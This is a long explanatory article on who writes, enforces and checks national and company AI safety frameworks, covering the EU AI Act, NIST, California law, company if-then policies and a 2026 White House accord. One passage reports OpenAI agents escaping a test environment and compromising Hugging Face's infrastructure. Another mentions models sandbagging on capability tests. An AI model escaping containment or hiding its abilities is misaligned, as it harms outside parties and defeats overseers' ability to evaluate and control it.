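# Government-led and industry-led AI safety frameworks: how countries choose, write and enforce them

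## What a national AI safety framework is, and what it means to lead one

An AI safety framework is a document in which a government, company or standards body sets out which risks from artificial intelligence to identify, test for and reduce, who must do this, and how. The risks range from a hospital tool that misreads scans to a model that helps a novice build a biological weapon. A national framework is one a country adopts for the AI its people build or use. The country can write its own, borrow one from abroad, accept companies' promises, or combine these.

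Most frameworks include similar steps. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a set of proposals the company addressed to India in 2023, centres on a defined process for finding and reducing risks, plus tests before a system goes into use. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a public agency, groups the work under four verbs in its AI Risk Management Framework: "govern" (assign responsibility inside the organisation), "map" (find out where a system could do harm), "measure" (test for that harm) and "manage" (decide what to do about it). The disputes are mostly about who decides the details and what happens to a company that ignores them.

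### Developers, deployers, standards and audits

Much of the recent argument concerns frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions and drafting a contract. Companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers. Training these models takes enormous amounts of computing, so lawmakers often identify them by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies to a model. The European Union (EU) sets one at 10^25 arithmetic operations. CeSIA's *National Governance*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, estimates that reaching it cost tens of millions of euros. EU officials can also apply the rules to a model below the threshold, for instance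 because it has very many users.

A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own product or service, such as a bank that offers its customers a chatbot built on OpenAI's model. Developers and deployers need different rules because they can do different things. Only the developer can change how a model learns or test it before anyone else has it, but the deployer knows how its own version will be used, which the developer doesn't. For example, it may be answering farmers' questions in Marathi about pesticide doses. Most countries have many deployers and no frontier developer.

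Many frontier developers also publish a company safety policy, which sets out how they will test their models and what safeguards they will apply. These policies often take an if-then form, in which the company promises a particular protection if tests show that a model can do some dangerous thing. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025. Companies tend to call these policies "frontier AI safety frameworks", which makes them easy to confuse with national frameworks.

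A standard is an agreed description of how to do something, detailed enough for a stranger to check whether somebody has done it. Laws depend on standards more than their readers may notice. The EU's AI Act requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the riskiest general-purpose models. CeSIA asks what level is adequate, what counts as the model's physical infrastructure, and what evidence would prove that a company has protected it. Until somebody answers these questions, neither the engineers who build the protection nor the inspectors who check it know what the rule requires. The legislature seldom answers them itself, so much of the power over the rule belongs to whoever does.

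Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, jointly publish the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how an organisation manages its AI work. Shared standards help make national rules interoperable, meaning that evidence of compliance in one country can count in another. Microsoft compares this to aviation, where common safety standards let an aeroplane fly from Delhi to New York without a refit.

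An independent audit is a check of a company's conduct against stated criteria by a body the company does not control. Without criteria, an auditor can offer only an opinion, and an auditor whom the company picks, pays and can dismiss is only weakly independent. Auditing differs from evaluation, in which testers probe the model itself, for example by trying to get its help with a cyberattack. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, evaluates models. Its first trends report, in December 2025, drew on research into more than 30 frontier systems, according to the overview *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026).

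### Four jobs

Leading a framework can mean writing it, making it compulsory, checking that companies comply, or punishing those that do not. One body could do all four jobs, but in practice several usually share them.

Writing a framework means deciding its content, down to details like the meaning of "adequate". This takes technical knowledge, and private companies hold most of it, as Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024) points out. Public bodies that write frameworks therefore tend to involve companies in the drafting. This creates a risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator or standard-setter comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public.

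A government normally needs a statute to make a framework compulsory, but it can also use its own purchasing to encourage companies to follow one. Microsoft suggested that governments write requirements from NIST's framework into their contracts for AI systems, starting with systems that affect people's rights or their access to services. A supplier that ignored the framework would only lose the government as a customer. Where no law or contract applies, a company's public promise is a voluntary commitment, and breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own.

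Checking requires access to the model, the test results and the people who ran the tests. The checker might be a regulator, a hired auditor, a public testing institute or the company's own staff. Checking can be voluntary. The British institute began testing models in 2023 with the developers' consent, although no statute required them to take part.

Punishment covers fines, orders to take a product off the market, and the loss of a certificate or a contract. It depends heavily on the other jobs, because a regulator cannot fine a company if the rule is too vague to break or if nobody saw the breach.

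CeSIA, drawing on a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, uses a three-part division instead: developing standards, showing regulators what developers are doing, and ensuring compliance. This works well enough as a list of what a government must build, but it groups duties with penalties, even though duties can apply long before penalties do. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, while the European Commission's power to fine the companies that provide them began only in August 2026.

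### What the two labels leave out

A framework is government-led if a public body decides its content, whether or not anybody has to follow it. It is industry-led if companies or their associations decide the content, even if a government endorses it. Both definitions depend only on who decides the content, so an official can't tell from the label "government-led" who will check compliance or who will bear the consequences of a breach.

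NIST's framework is the clearest example of one that is government-led but voluntary. A public agency wrote it, and civil society groups and technology companies, including Microsoft, took part. No general law requires companies to follow it.

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed an accord at the White House. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, told reporters that the company leaders had drafted its principles, according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026), in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. If he is right, the framework is industry-led, even though the president signed it and published it himself. The companies also carry it out. Under the text quoted in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company runs its own safety controls, appoints an internal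 team to check them, brings in an outside auditor or evaluator, and has a board committee oversee all of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, by Duball, notes that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish.

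The label "government-led" can be used loosely, as it was in Microsoft's advice to India. The first recommendation was to "implement and build upon new government-led AI safety frameworks". Under that heading, the company praised NIST's framework, the then-forthcoming ISO/IEC 42001, which no government writes, and the Frontier Model Forum, a body that Microsoft had just launched with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others.

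Co-regulation falls between government-led and industry-led frameworks: the law sets the duties, and companies or private bodies help write the detail or check compliance. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center places countries on a line from laissez-faire (where it put the United States in 2024) through co-regulation (the EU) to command-and-control (China). The line is useful for a first look at a country, but it gives each country a single position. That no longer fits the United States, where the federal government relies on voluntary promises from the same companies that California binds by statute.

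### Six instruments, job by job

The EU row covers only the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. A company can follow the accompanying code of practice to show that it meets the Act's duties.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Who makes it compulsory | Who checks | Who punishes | In one line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | A US agency, with companies and civil society | Nobody, unless a law or contract adopts it | The organisation that uses it | Nobody | A public text for voluntary use |
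| ISO/IEC 42001 | Committees of experts from national standards bodies, many of them from industry | Nobody, unless a law or customer demands it | Private certifiers, whom the client pays | The certifier, by withdrawing the certificate | A check on how an organisation manages AI, which does not show that a given model is safe |
| EU AI Act with its code of practice | Legislators for the duties; independent experts for the code, after consulting companies and others | EU law for the duties; nobody for the code | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Co-regulation with a public enforcer |
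| California's frontier AI law | The legislature for the duties; each large developer for its own policy | State law | Mainly the developer, which must report serious incidents to the state | The state's attorney general, through civil penalties | The state holds a company to the policy it wrote |
| A company safety policy | The company | Nobody, unless a law such as California's requires one | The company, sometimes with testers it chooses | Nobody directly | A promise the company can rewrite |
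| The 2026 White House accord | Company leaders, by Zuckerberg's account | Nobody | An internal team, a hired auditor and a board committee | Nobody | Self-regulation that a president endorses |

In five of the six rows, the company either checks itself or pays whoever checks it. The EU is the exception, though its AI Office still depends a good deal on documents that companies prepare. Only the EU and California rows include financial penalties. Bengio and colleagues likewise found in February 2026 that most efforts to manage the risks of advanced AI were still voluntary, with a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into law.

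California is the unusual case in the table because it wrote little technical content of its own, yet it can penalise a large developer for breaking the developer's own policy. This means the legislature doesn't have to know what good testing looks like, but it also gives a cautious company a reason to promise less.

### From 2023 to December 2026

- January 2023: NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework.
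- July 2023: seven US companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House.
- August 2023: Microsoft published its proposals for India.
- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which made developers of the most powerful models report on their training and tests.
- November 2023: governments held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in England.
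- December 2023: ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001.
- May 2024: 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety policies.
- August 2024: the EU's AI Act entered into force.
- January 2025: Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office.
- July 2025: the European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose models.
- August 2025: the Act's duties for those models began to apply.
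- September 2025: California enacted its frontier AI law.
- February 2026: India hosted the AI Impact Summit.
- May 2026: the White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).
- August 2026: the Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models.
- August 2026: the White House and leading AI companies settled on a voluntary testing framework and kept its text private, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.
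- September 2026: Trump and six companies signed the accord.
- December 2026: the six companies agreed the first dates for carrying it out.

The United States introduced a reporting duty and dropped it within fifteen months, then relied on voluntary arrangements even after the White House had grown worried about the newest models. The European Union instead added duties first and fines later. Neither approach put one party in charge of everything, so it is more useful for officials to ask which of the four jobs a government should keep for itself than whether the state or the industry should lead. Each job a government keeps has its own requirement: experts to write the rules, a legal basis for imposing them, inspectors with enough access to check compliance, and the willingness to penalise companies whose products the country may badly want.

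## Deciding who should lead: the arguments on each side

By 2026 OpenAI and Google were both asking for a framework, which leaves the question of who should lead it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) laid out a plan for a federal framework in June, and Walker (2026) set out Google's plan three weeks later in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*.

### Costs that fall on outsiders

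In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped a closed test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models. LawAI (2026), a legal research institute, lists the breach among several containment failures that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that summer. Hugging Face had no say in how carefully OpenAI built its test environment. A company that decides for itself how much care to take will tend to take too little when others bear much of the loss.

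An invented example shows how large the gap can be. A precaution costs a firm 30 a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident from 5% to 1%. An accident would cost the firm 400 and other people 1,600. Lowering the chance by 4 percentage points saves the firm an average of 4% of 400, or 16 a year, which is less than the precaution costs, so the firm declines. Counting everybody's losses, the precaution would save 4% of 2,000, or 80 a year, so the firm's decision leaves society 50 a year worse off.

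Now suppose a law makes the firm compensate its victims.

| Liability per accident | Firm's average yearly saving | Decision at a cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% of 400 = 16 | Declines |
| 200 | 4% of 600 = 24 | Declines |
| 350 | 4% of 750 = 30 | Breaks even |
| 1,600 | 4% of 2,000 = 80 | Buys |

The precaution becomes profitable for the firm once its liability exceeds 350. This is under a quarter of the harm to outsiders, so the law can change the firm's decision without making it pay for all of that harm. But a liability near 350 would still leave some worthwhile precautions unbought. Society would gain from an equally effective precaution that cost 60, for example, but a firm facing a liability of 350 would refuse to buy it.

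The example leaves out several things that real firms face, including reputation. If an accident drove away customers worth another 350, the firm would buy the precaution without any law. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, reviews the economics of accidents and finds that markets discipline firms better when accidents harm their own customers than when they harm strangers. A bad accident at one AI company would also hurt its competitors' reputations, so the careless company would bear only part of the reputational damage.

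Insurance can improve safety, because an insurer that can see which precautions a firm takes will charge it less for taking them. But a firm with cover also has less reason to be careful, which can make safety worse. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could make frontier developers safer, but only if the law required the developers to buy cover for catastrophes.

Insolvency weakens the effect of liability. If the firm has only 700 to lose, an accident can't cost it more than 700, whatever a court awards. The precaution then saves it at most 28 on average, so it declines the precaution under any liability law. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental law that firms take less care when bankruptcy caps their losses.

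The probabilities are also far less certain for frontier models than 5% and 1% suggest. This uncertainty matters much more to a government than to the uninsured firm with no liability, which would save only 20 even if a precaution removed the whole 5% risk. If the precaution actually cuts the risk by just one point, it saves society 20 a year, and a government that makes it compulsory wastes 10.

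The example gives a good reason to make firms pay for harm to others, but a weaker one for a government to write the list of precautions, because a court could impose the 350 without any list. The better argument for rules in advance is that lawsuits come too late for a catastrophe, and there may be nobody able to pay. *Governance at a Crossroads*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper by Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues (2025), argues that litigation and antitrust cases usually start only after the harm, so they are little use against the largest risks.

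### Competitive pressure and a common baseline

Even a firm that wants to spend money on safety may hesitate if its competitors won't. Trout argues that competition for market share leads frontier developers to move research money away from safety. Safety research also costs a lot up front, and competitors can use much of what it discovers. A rule that binds every firm keeps careful firms from losing ground to less careful ones.

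Companies could in principle bind each other to safety rules, and most of the large ones already belong to the Frontier Model Forum. But the forum has no legal authority, compulsory membership or government oversight, and Elon Musk's xAI did not join, according to an article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security. Because membership is voluntary, the firm most tempted to cut corners can stay out.

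Competition can also lead firms to spend more than they should on safety. Trout describes economic models in which this happens when firms sell very similar products and each wants the other's customers. The extra spending could help someone who relies on a chatbot for medical advice, but it would do little for a company in Hugging Face's position, because it was not a customer of the product that harmed it.

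Countries also compete with each other over AI. A US congressional staffer told Carvão and colleagues of a fear that Congress would look back in three years and find that China had overtaken American AI. A government can reduce this problem by applying its rules to everyone who sells in its market, wherever they train their models, though some sellers may then choose not to sell there.

A common baseline also helps deployers. A bank choosing between two models can compare their safety only if both developers ran similar tests. But the baseline is common only if one authority sets it, and US states considered 636 AI bills and passed more than a hundred in 2023 and 2024, by Carvão and colleagues' count. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) quotes Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, as saying that states built their privacy laws on different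 models, so a firm may not be able to satisfy them all by following the strictest. Her colleague Londoño (2026) accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal AI framework could help both consumers and industry, provided it replaces the state laws, which is a substantial concession to the case for government leadership from someone at Cato.

### Legitimacy

Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help someone build a weapon, but how much of that risk a country should accept in exchange for better medicines is a political question. The people who would live with the answer have a claim to decide it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, includes a call for international limits on AI, on the grounds that defining what is safe "should not be left to the industry alone".

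Anthropic withheld its Mythos model because it might enable cyberattacks. Tech Policy Press' *The White House wants to vet AI models* acknowledges that people saw this as responsible, but objects to a system in which public safety depends on who happens to be chief executive.

Private negotiation also affects which problems a framework covers. In AI Now Institute's *Top tech firms commit to AI safeguards*, Amba Kak said of the 2023 White House commitments that the companies had agreed to deal with problems "comfortable to business as usual". The commitments did not cover competition and discrimination, which might have affected the companies' business models.

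Governments can be just as secretive as companies, as the White House was with its August 2026 testing framework. Tech Policy Press argues that a federal review staffed from the intelligence agencies and open to pressure from large technology firms would be no better than leaving the decisions to companies. The legitimacy argument supports rules that officials write in public and that voters can punish them for, so a ministry's signature isn't enough to make it apply to a confidential deal.

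### Reusing public work

A country that starts from an existing public framework can skip years of drafting, though the time saved depends on how well the framework suits the country. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares US state bills, the EU's AI Act and voluntary company frameworks up to June 2026, found broad agreement on the outline but disagreement over definitions and scope. Those details decide which companies a rule covers, so a country that borrows a framework still has to work them out. International standards have a similar gap. In *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) say it is unclear what to standardise for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

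A ministry could copy a company's safety policy in an afternoon, so speed alone doesn't favour governments. A public text has the advantage that none of the firms it covers can rewrite it. Governments still can, and the United States often has. A 2026 Hoover Institution paper describes the changes in federal policy: the repeal of Biden's order, a December 2025 order against state AI laws, a March 2026 request to Congress for one national standard, and a voluntary testing scheme in June that replaced a more ambitious draft Trump had withdrawn. A country is therefore safer copying the parts it wants into its own rules than referring to a foreign document that may change.

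### What companies know and how fast they can act

The first argument for industry leadership is expertise. According to Tech Policy Press, private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and most of the researchers who could evaluate frontier models work for the companies that build them. Officials who write rules without these researchers' help are more likely to require the useless precaution in the accident example.

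Companies don't know everything that matters. An employee of one frontier developer told Carvão and colleagues that it tests for some catastrophic risks with US national laboratories, because "legally, we probably couldn't test it on our own". Governments can also hire experts, although they have been slow to pay for them. In the same interviews, one congressional staffer said the US AI Safety Institute, the public body that tested models at the time, needed more capacity, and another was "not convinced" that its work was good enough. All this is a strong reason to involve companies, but it doesn't entitle them to decide how much danger other people should accept.

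Legislatures are slow, too. Members of the US Congress introduced at least 150 AI bills in 2023 and 2024, but only 17 got out of committee and none became law. A policy adviser told Carvão and colleagues that an idea usually takes two to five years to mature in Congress.

Polyakova takes this argument furthest in *How — and who — should govern AI?* She heads the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, and published the piece on the day Trump signed his June 2026 order. She argues that lawmakers can't foresee what AI will do, that AI outgrew the EU's AI Act within two years, and that the Act's focus on risk has held Europe back. She suggests the future may lie in "bottom-up governance", meaning safeguards that companies build into their models, code and computing infrastructure.

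Her complaint about pace is fair, but her claim about Europe's lag is weaker. The leading developers were already American and Chinese when the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect, and she doesn't estimate how much the law widened the gap. The pace problem also applies mainly to technical detail. Brookings' *With AI we need both competition and safety* proposes basing the law on a duty of care, an old legal principle that requires anyone who provides a product to anticipate and reduce the harm it may do. Government would oversee safety standards without dictating practices. Such a duty would still apply when a new model comes out, but companies would have to guess what it requires until somebody specifies it.

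A company can also weaken its own policy as quickly as it can improve it.

### Mistakes in law and politicised regulators

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center notes that a legislature that moves against every imaginable risk may stifle the technology, while one that waits may lose its chance to steer the industry. People who favour industry leadership worry more about stifling the technology. Londoño, in a *Washington Examiner* column, warns against rigid rules for a technology whose benefits nobody yet fully understands. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes the fullest version of this view, in which the state enforces existing laws and helps companies regulate themselves. The writer Adam Thierer calls it "permissionless innovation".

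Most of the numbers in this debate come from privacy law. Truth on the Market cites a 2022 study in which 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU adopted its privacy regulation, and an estimate that complying with California's privacy law cost businesses $55 billion. These figures are a poor guide to frontier safety rules because privacy laws reach a huge number of ordinary businesses, while a rule for frontier developers might cover a dozen companies. A count of missing apps also can't show how many would have been worth having.

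A better objection is that regulation burdens newcomers. The Cato Institute's *Why AI overregulation could kill world's next tech revolution* argues that rules based on model size or computing power favour large firms. A high compute threshold addresses much of this concern by exempting most start-ups. But a young company that grows past the threshold faces much the same fixed compliance costs as Google, with far less revenue to cover them.

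A government can reverse a mistake in law, as the quick revocation of Biden's order showed, but it may not be able to undo the release of a dangerous model. This favours early rules that are easy to repeal, such as a duty to report test results, over ones that create a whole licensing industry.

Officials may also misuse their power. In 2026 the White House set up testing that was officially voluntary. When Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from them, including those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down for everybody. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the result a disguised licensing system. He writes that the government relied on verbal evidence and published no expert evaluation, and that Anthropic had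 to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

This example damages the case for government leadership, but Londoño doesn't conclude that companies should lead. He dislikes the way the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, but notes that it must at least follow a known procedure, decide on technical grounds and answer to Congress. He wants a statute that limits the rules to significant risks and lets courts and legislators check the officials. Where courts can't restrain ministers, a statute would protect companies less, so the argument for keeping enforcement powers narrow is stronger.

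### Regulatory capture

Firms rarely need bribes to capture a regulator. A few firms have a lot of money at stake in each rule and can pay people to track it full time. The public may have more at stake in total, but each person's share is so small that few attend the meetings. Officials also depend on the firms for information and may hope to work for them later.

Government rules can come to serve the industry they regulate, as happened in US broadcasting. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* recounts that broadcast licences were originally meant to promote diverse voices, competition and fairness, as well as prevent interference. At the industry's urging, the government gradually weakened or dropped those expectations, and the licences came to protect the businesses that held them.

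Some of the same conditions exist in AI. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, which issues broadcast licences, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025) that three companies control two-thirds of the computing power for AI. A Senate staffer told Carvão and colleagues that there had already been "some capture" of the Senate's AI policy. They also found from industry interviews that smaller firms mostly went along with the large ones. These are opinions from anonymous interviews, but the staffers were well placed to form them.

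Regulatory capture doesn't always produce lax rules. A large firm may welcome a strict rule that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow, which makes companies' requests for regulation harder to interpret. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) argues that industries don't normally lobby for their own regulation, so the developers' warnings should end the debate over whether government needs to act. That conclusion is hasty, because although the warnings may be entirely sincere, legislators should still ask what each proposal would make its sponsor give up. Google's proposal, for instance, would have a federally overseen, "industry-backed" organisation set the standards and would leave audits voluntary.

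Under an industry-led framework, the body that writes the rules answers to the firms from the start, so it has less independence to lose. The risk is instead that firms capture the parties meant to be neutral, such as an auditor that wants to keep its client. A government's endorsement can increase this risk by making a private arrangement look public.

Self-regulation doesn't always stay private. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) examines the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a popular model for AI regulation. FINRA is a private body that makes and enforces rules for US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In 1934 Congress left the stock exchanges largely to govern themselves, and the SEC's chairman spoke of keeping a shotgun "behind the door" in case it was needed. Private supervision had gaps, and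 in 1975 Congress gave the SEC far more power over the exchanges' rules.

Frazier, who is also at Cato, expects the same pressure in AI. A private body that could block the release of a model would have something close to a government's power over a company, and the US Constitution limits how much of this power Congress can give to private parties. Close public supervision would fix that but bring back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. He would let competing private bodies develop tests and standards, and leave decisions to punish a company or stop a release to a public agency.

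### Where the main voices stood in 2025 and 2026

Wheeler, now at the Brookings Institution, argues for public oversight, and asks in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* how to ensure that AI companies make decisions in the public interest. After the White House accord, Wheeler (2026) objected in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that it lets the companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* calls for enforceable obligations and an expert federal agency. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), also at Brookings, look for a middle way between self-regulation and strict approval before release in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, and want civil society to take part. They believe only legislation can restore Americans' trust in AI, which is plausible but hard to test in advance.

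Cato's writers are friendlier to the accord. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londoño, 2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves questions open. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londoño, 2026), published a month later, sees room for light-touch legislation on the main concerns. In 2026, Cato therefore wanted one national statute, few duties and firm limits on officials, and did not oppose AI law in general.

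CEPA has published more than one view. Polyakova doubts that governments can lead at all. *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* proposes that industry write the standards under government oversight, as it does for the US electricity grid, and suggests that the Frontier Model Forum could grow into the body that writes them. It concedes that AI developers will prefer the status quo.

The Harvard paper by Carvão and colleagues proposes a Dynamic Governance Model, intended to combine industry's speed with penalties that industry doesn't control. Government first sets the policy goals. Public bodies and companies then write evaluation standards together, and independent auditors compete to check compliance with them. Legislatures, agencies and courts decide who is liable when something goes wrong. The next version of the standards draws on what the auditors and courts learn.

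The paper recognises that powerful firms might capture the standards and suggests several safeguards. It is less convincing on how the model would be adopted. The model needs decisive action from Congress, but the paper's own interviews depict a Congress that feels little urgency and seldom acts against the wishes of major companies. The paper also leaves lawmakers to choose which risks and companies to cover, and much of the disagreement is over those choices.

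Despite their different labels, Harvard, Google, Frazier, Lawfare and CEPA's electricity piece all give people outside government a large part in writing technical standards. They differ over how much the state can make compulsory. Lawfare's version makes membership compulsory and lets the government change the rules, while Google's makes audits voluntary. Ball (2025) proposes optional certification by government-authorised private bodies, which would protect developers who join from lawsuits over their customers' misuse. In the accident example, that protection moves the firm back up the table towards zero liability, so the certifier has to require the precaution. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) concludes that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

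### When each case is strongest

The case for government leadership is strongest for rare, severe harm to people who never chose the product, especially if the damage could exceed what the developer owns. Test environments that keep agents away from other companies' systems are a good example of a precaution against such harm. A developer's concern for its reputation gives these outsiders limited protection, competitors gain by spending less on precautions, and by the time a court rules, the developer may have no money left to pay damages. The case also depends on having a regulator that can tell useful precautions from useless ones and must give reasons for its decisions.

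Industry leadership works best where customers suffer most of the harm, notice it quickly and can switch suppliers. A coding assistant that introduces small bugs is a good example, because failures are frequent enough to learn from and its developer loses business if it doesn't fix them. The argument for industry leadership is stronger when testing methods change every few months, or when officials have no testers of their own and have a history of punishing companies they dislike.

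The choice is hardest when AI poses a serious danger to strangers and the government can't assess it. The government can still charge companies for the harm they cause, require them to report accidents, and adopt technical requirements from a public body abroad. It can wait to write its own detailed tests until it has people who can run them.

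## Checking what companies promised and what they did

A government that can't yet test models itself has to rely heavily on what frontier developers promise. Researchers have compared many of those promises with what the companies publish. On average, companies had public evidence that they had kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Companies' own policies also leave many of the hardest decisions to company discretion.

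### How a company safety policy works

Most company safety policies centre on an if-then commitment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out the steps a good policy would contain, borrowing from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The company starts by naming the danger. Meta's policy, for instance, describes a model that can break into a corporate network from start to finish without human help, even if the network is fully patched and requires multi-factor authentication. This gives testers something more definite to look for than "cyber risk".

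The company then picks a threshold, a test result that will trigger its safeguards. For example, it might build 20 practice networks with the defences Meta describes and set the threshold at a model breaking into two of them. The company should base that number on how much harm it has decided it is prepared to risk, such as a sum of economic damage or a number of deaths. The threshold should also leave a safety margin, because a model's abilities can improve faster than the company expects.

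Next, the company runs the model on the practice networks. A careless test can miss a dangerous ability, for example if the testers give the model worse tools than a criminal would. The model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even an accurate result goes out of date once outsiders find better ways to use the model, so the company has to keep testing after release.

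Suppose the model breaks into three networks, which puts it over the threshold. The company must then apply the matching safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, because a thief could run the model without the company's restrictions. Others limit what customers can do, such as filters that block requests for help with an attack. The safeguards need a threshold too, such as a requirement that the filters stop 99% of attempts by hired attackers. Without one, a company could install a weak filter and claim it had kept its promise.

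If the filters stop only 90%, the company holds the model back until it can do better. This step is expensive because customers may go to a competitor in the meantime. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos suggests a developer will sometimes accept the cost. But Stelling and colleagues found that most policies use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say. A company with such a policy could release the imaginary model with its 90% filters without breaking a promise.

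### What companies have promised together

Companies have also made promises in groups. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It is a non-profit industry association that publishes technical reports on how to carry out safety policies and gives its members a private way to share information about risks. Privacy makes sense because a company that discovers a new way around its safeguards may want to warn competitors without making the method public. But it also prevents outsiders from telling how much the members share.

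The 2023 White House commitments cover eight subjects in three pages. The companies promised to:

- red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find out how it can go wrong
- share information about risks with each other and with governments
- protect the weights of unreleased models
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated images and audio
- publish what their models can and can't do
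- research risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer.

Seven companies signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The July 2023 text applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, while the September text applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Both were to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, and they stayed in effect after Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI.

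The Seoul commitments of May 2024 drew signatories from more countries. The 16 original signatories included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu AI and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. They promised to publish if-then policies before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to hold back a model if no safeguard could keep its risks acceptable.

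More companies joined later. Stelling and colleagues list 12 that had published a policy and six that had promised one but not published it: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. These failures are unusually clear because anyone can check whether a company has published a document.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. They promised to set up safety teams, red-team their models and be open about what the models can and can't do. The alliance works closely with a research institute under China's industry ministry, so these pledges may not be purely industry-led. They cover some companies that did not sign the Seoul commitments, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

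### Turning a vague promise into a yes-or-no question

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the fullest check of any of these promises in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text. For each of the 16 companies, they then assessed whether public evidence showed that it had done what each indicator described, making 480 yes-or-no judgements in total.

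The researchers used only what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, excluding leaks and news reports. Two of them independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the commitments, so a company and a ministry reading the same documents would probably disagree too.

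The commitment on model weights shows how the scoring worked. Companies promised to keep weights in an "appropriately secure environment", limit access to staff who need it for their jobs, and run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats, meaning employees who might steal or leak the weights. Because "appropriately" and "robust" are so vague, a company could count almost any measure as meeting the commitment, so the researchers wrote a stricter test for each part. The full version of Wang and colleagues' paper includes the tests and scores.

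| Promise | What counts | What doesn't count | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A secure environment | Security controls specifically for the weights | General cloud security | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Insider threat detection | A programme that covers the company's own models or AI services | Selling such a service to clients | No | Yes | No | No |
| Limited access | Limits specifically on access to the weights | Limits on access to data or code | Yes | No | Yes | No |
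| Score | | | 67% | 67% | 33% | 0% |

OpenAI earned its two points by describing secure research environments and a system that controls which employees can access its model weights. Nvidia sells relevant security services but didn't clearly disclose that it used them on its own models.

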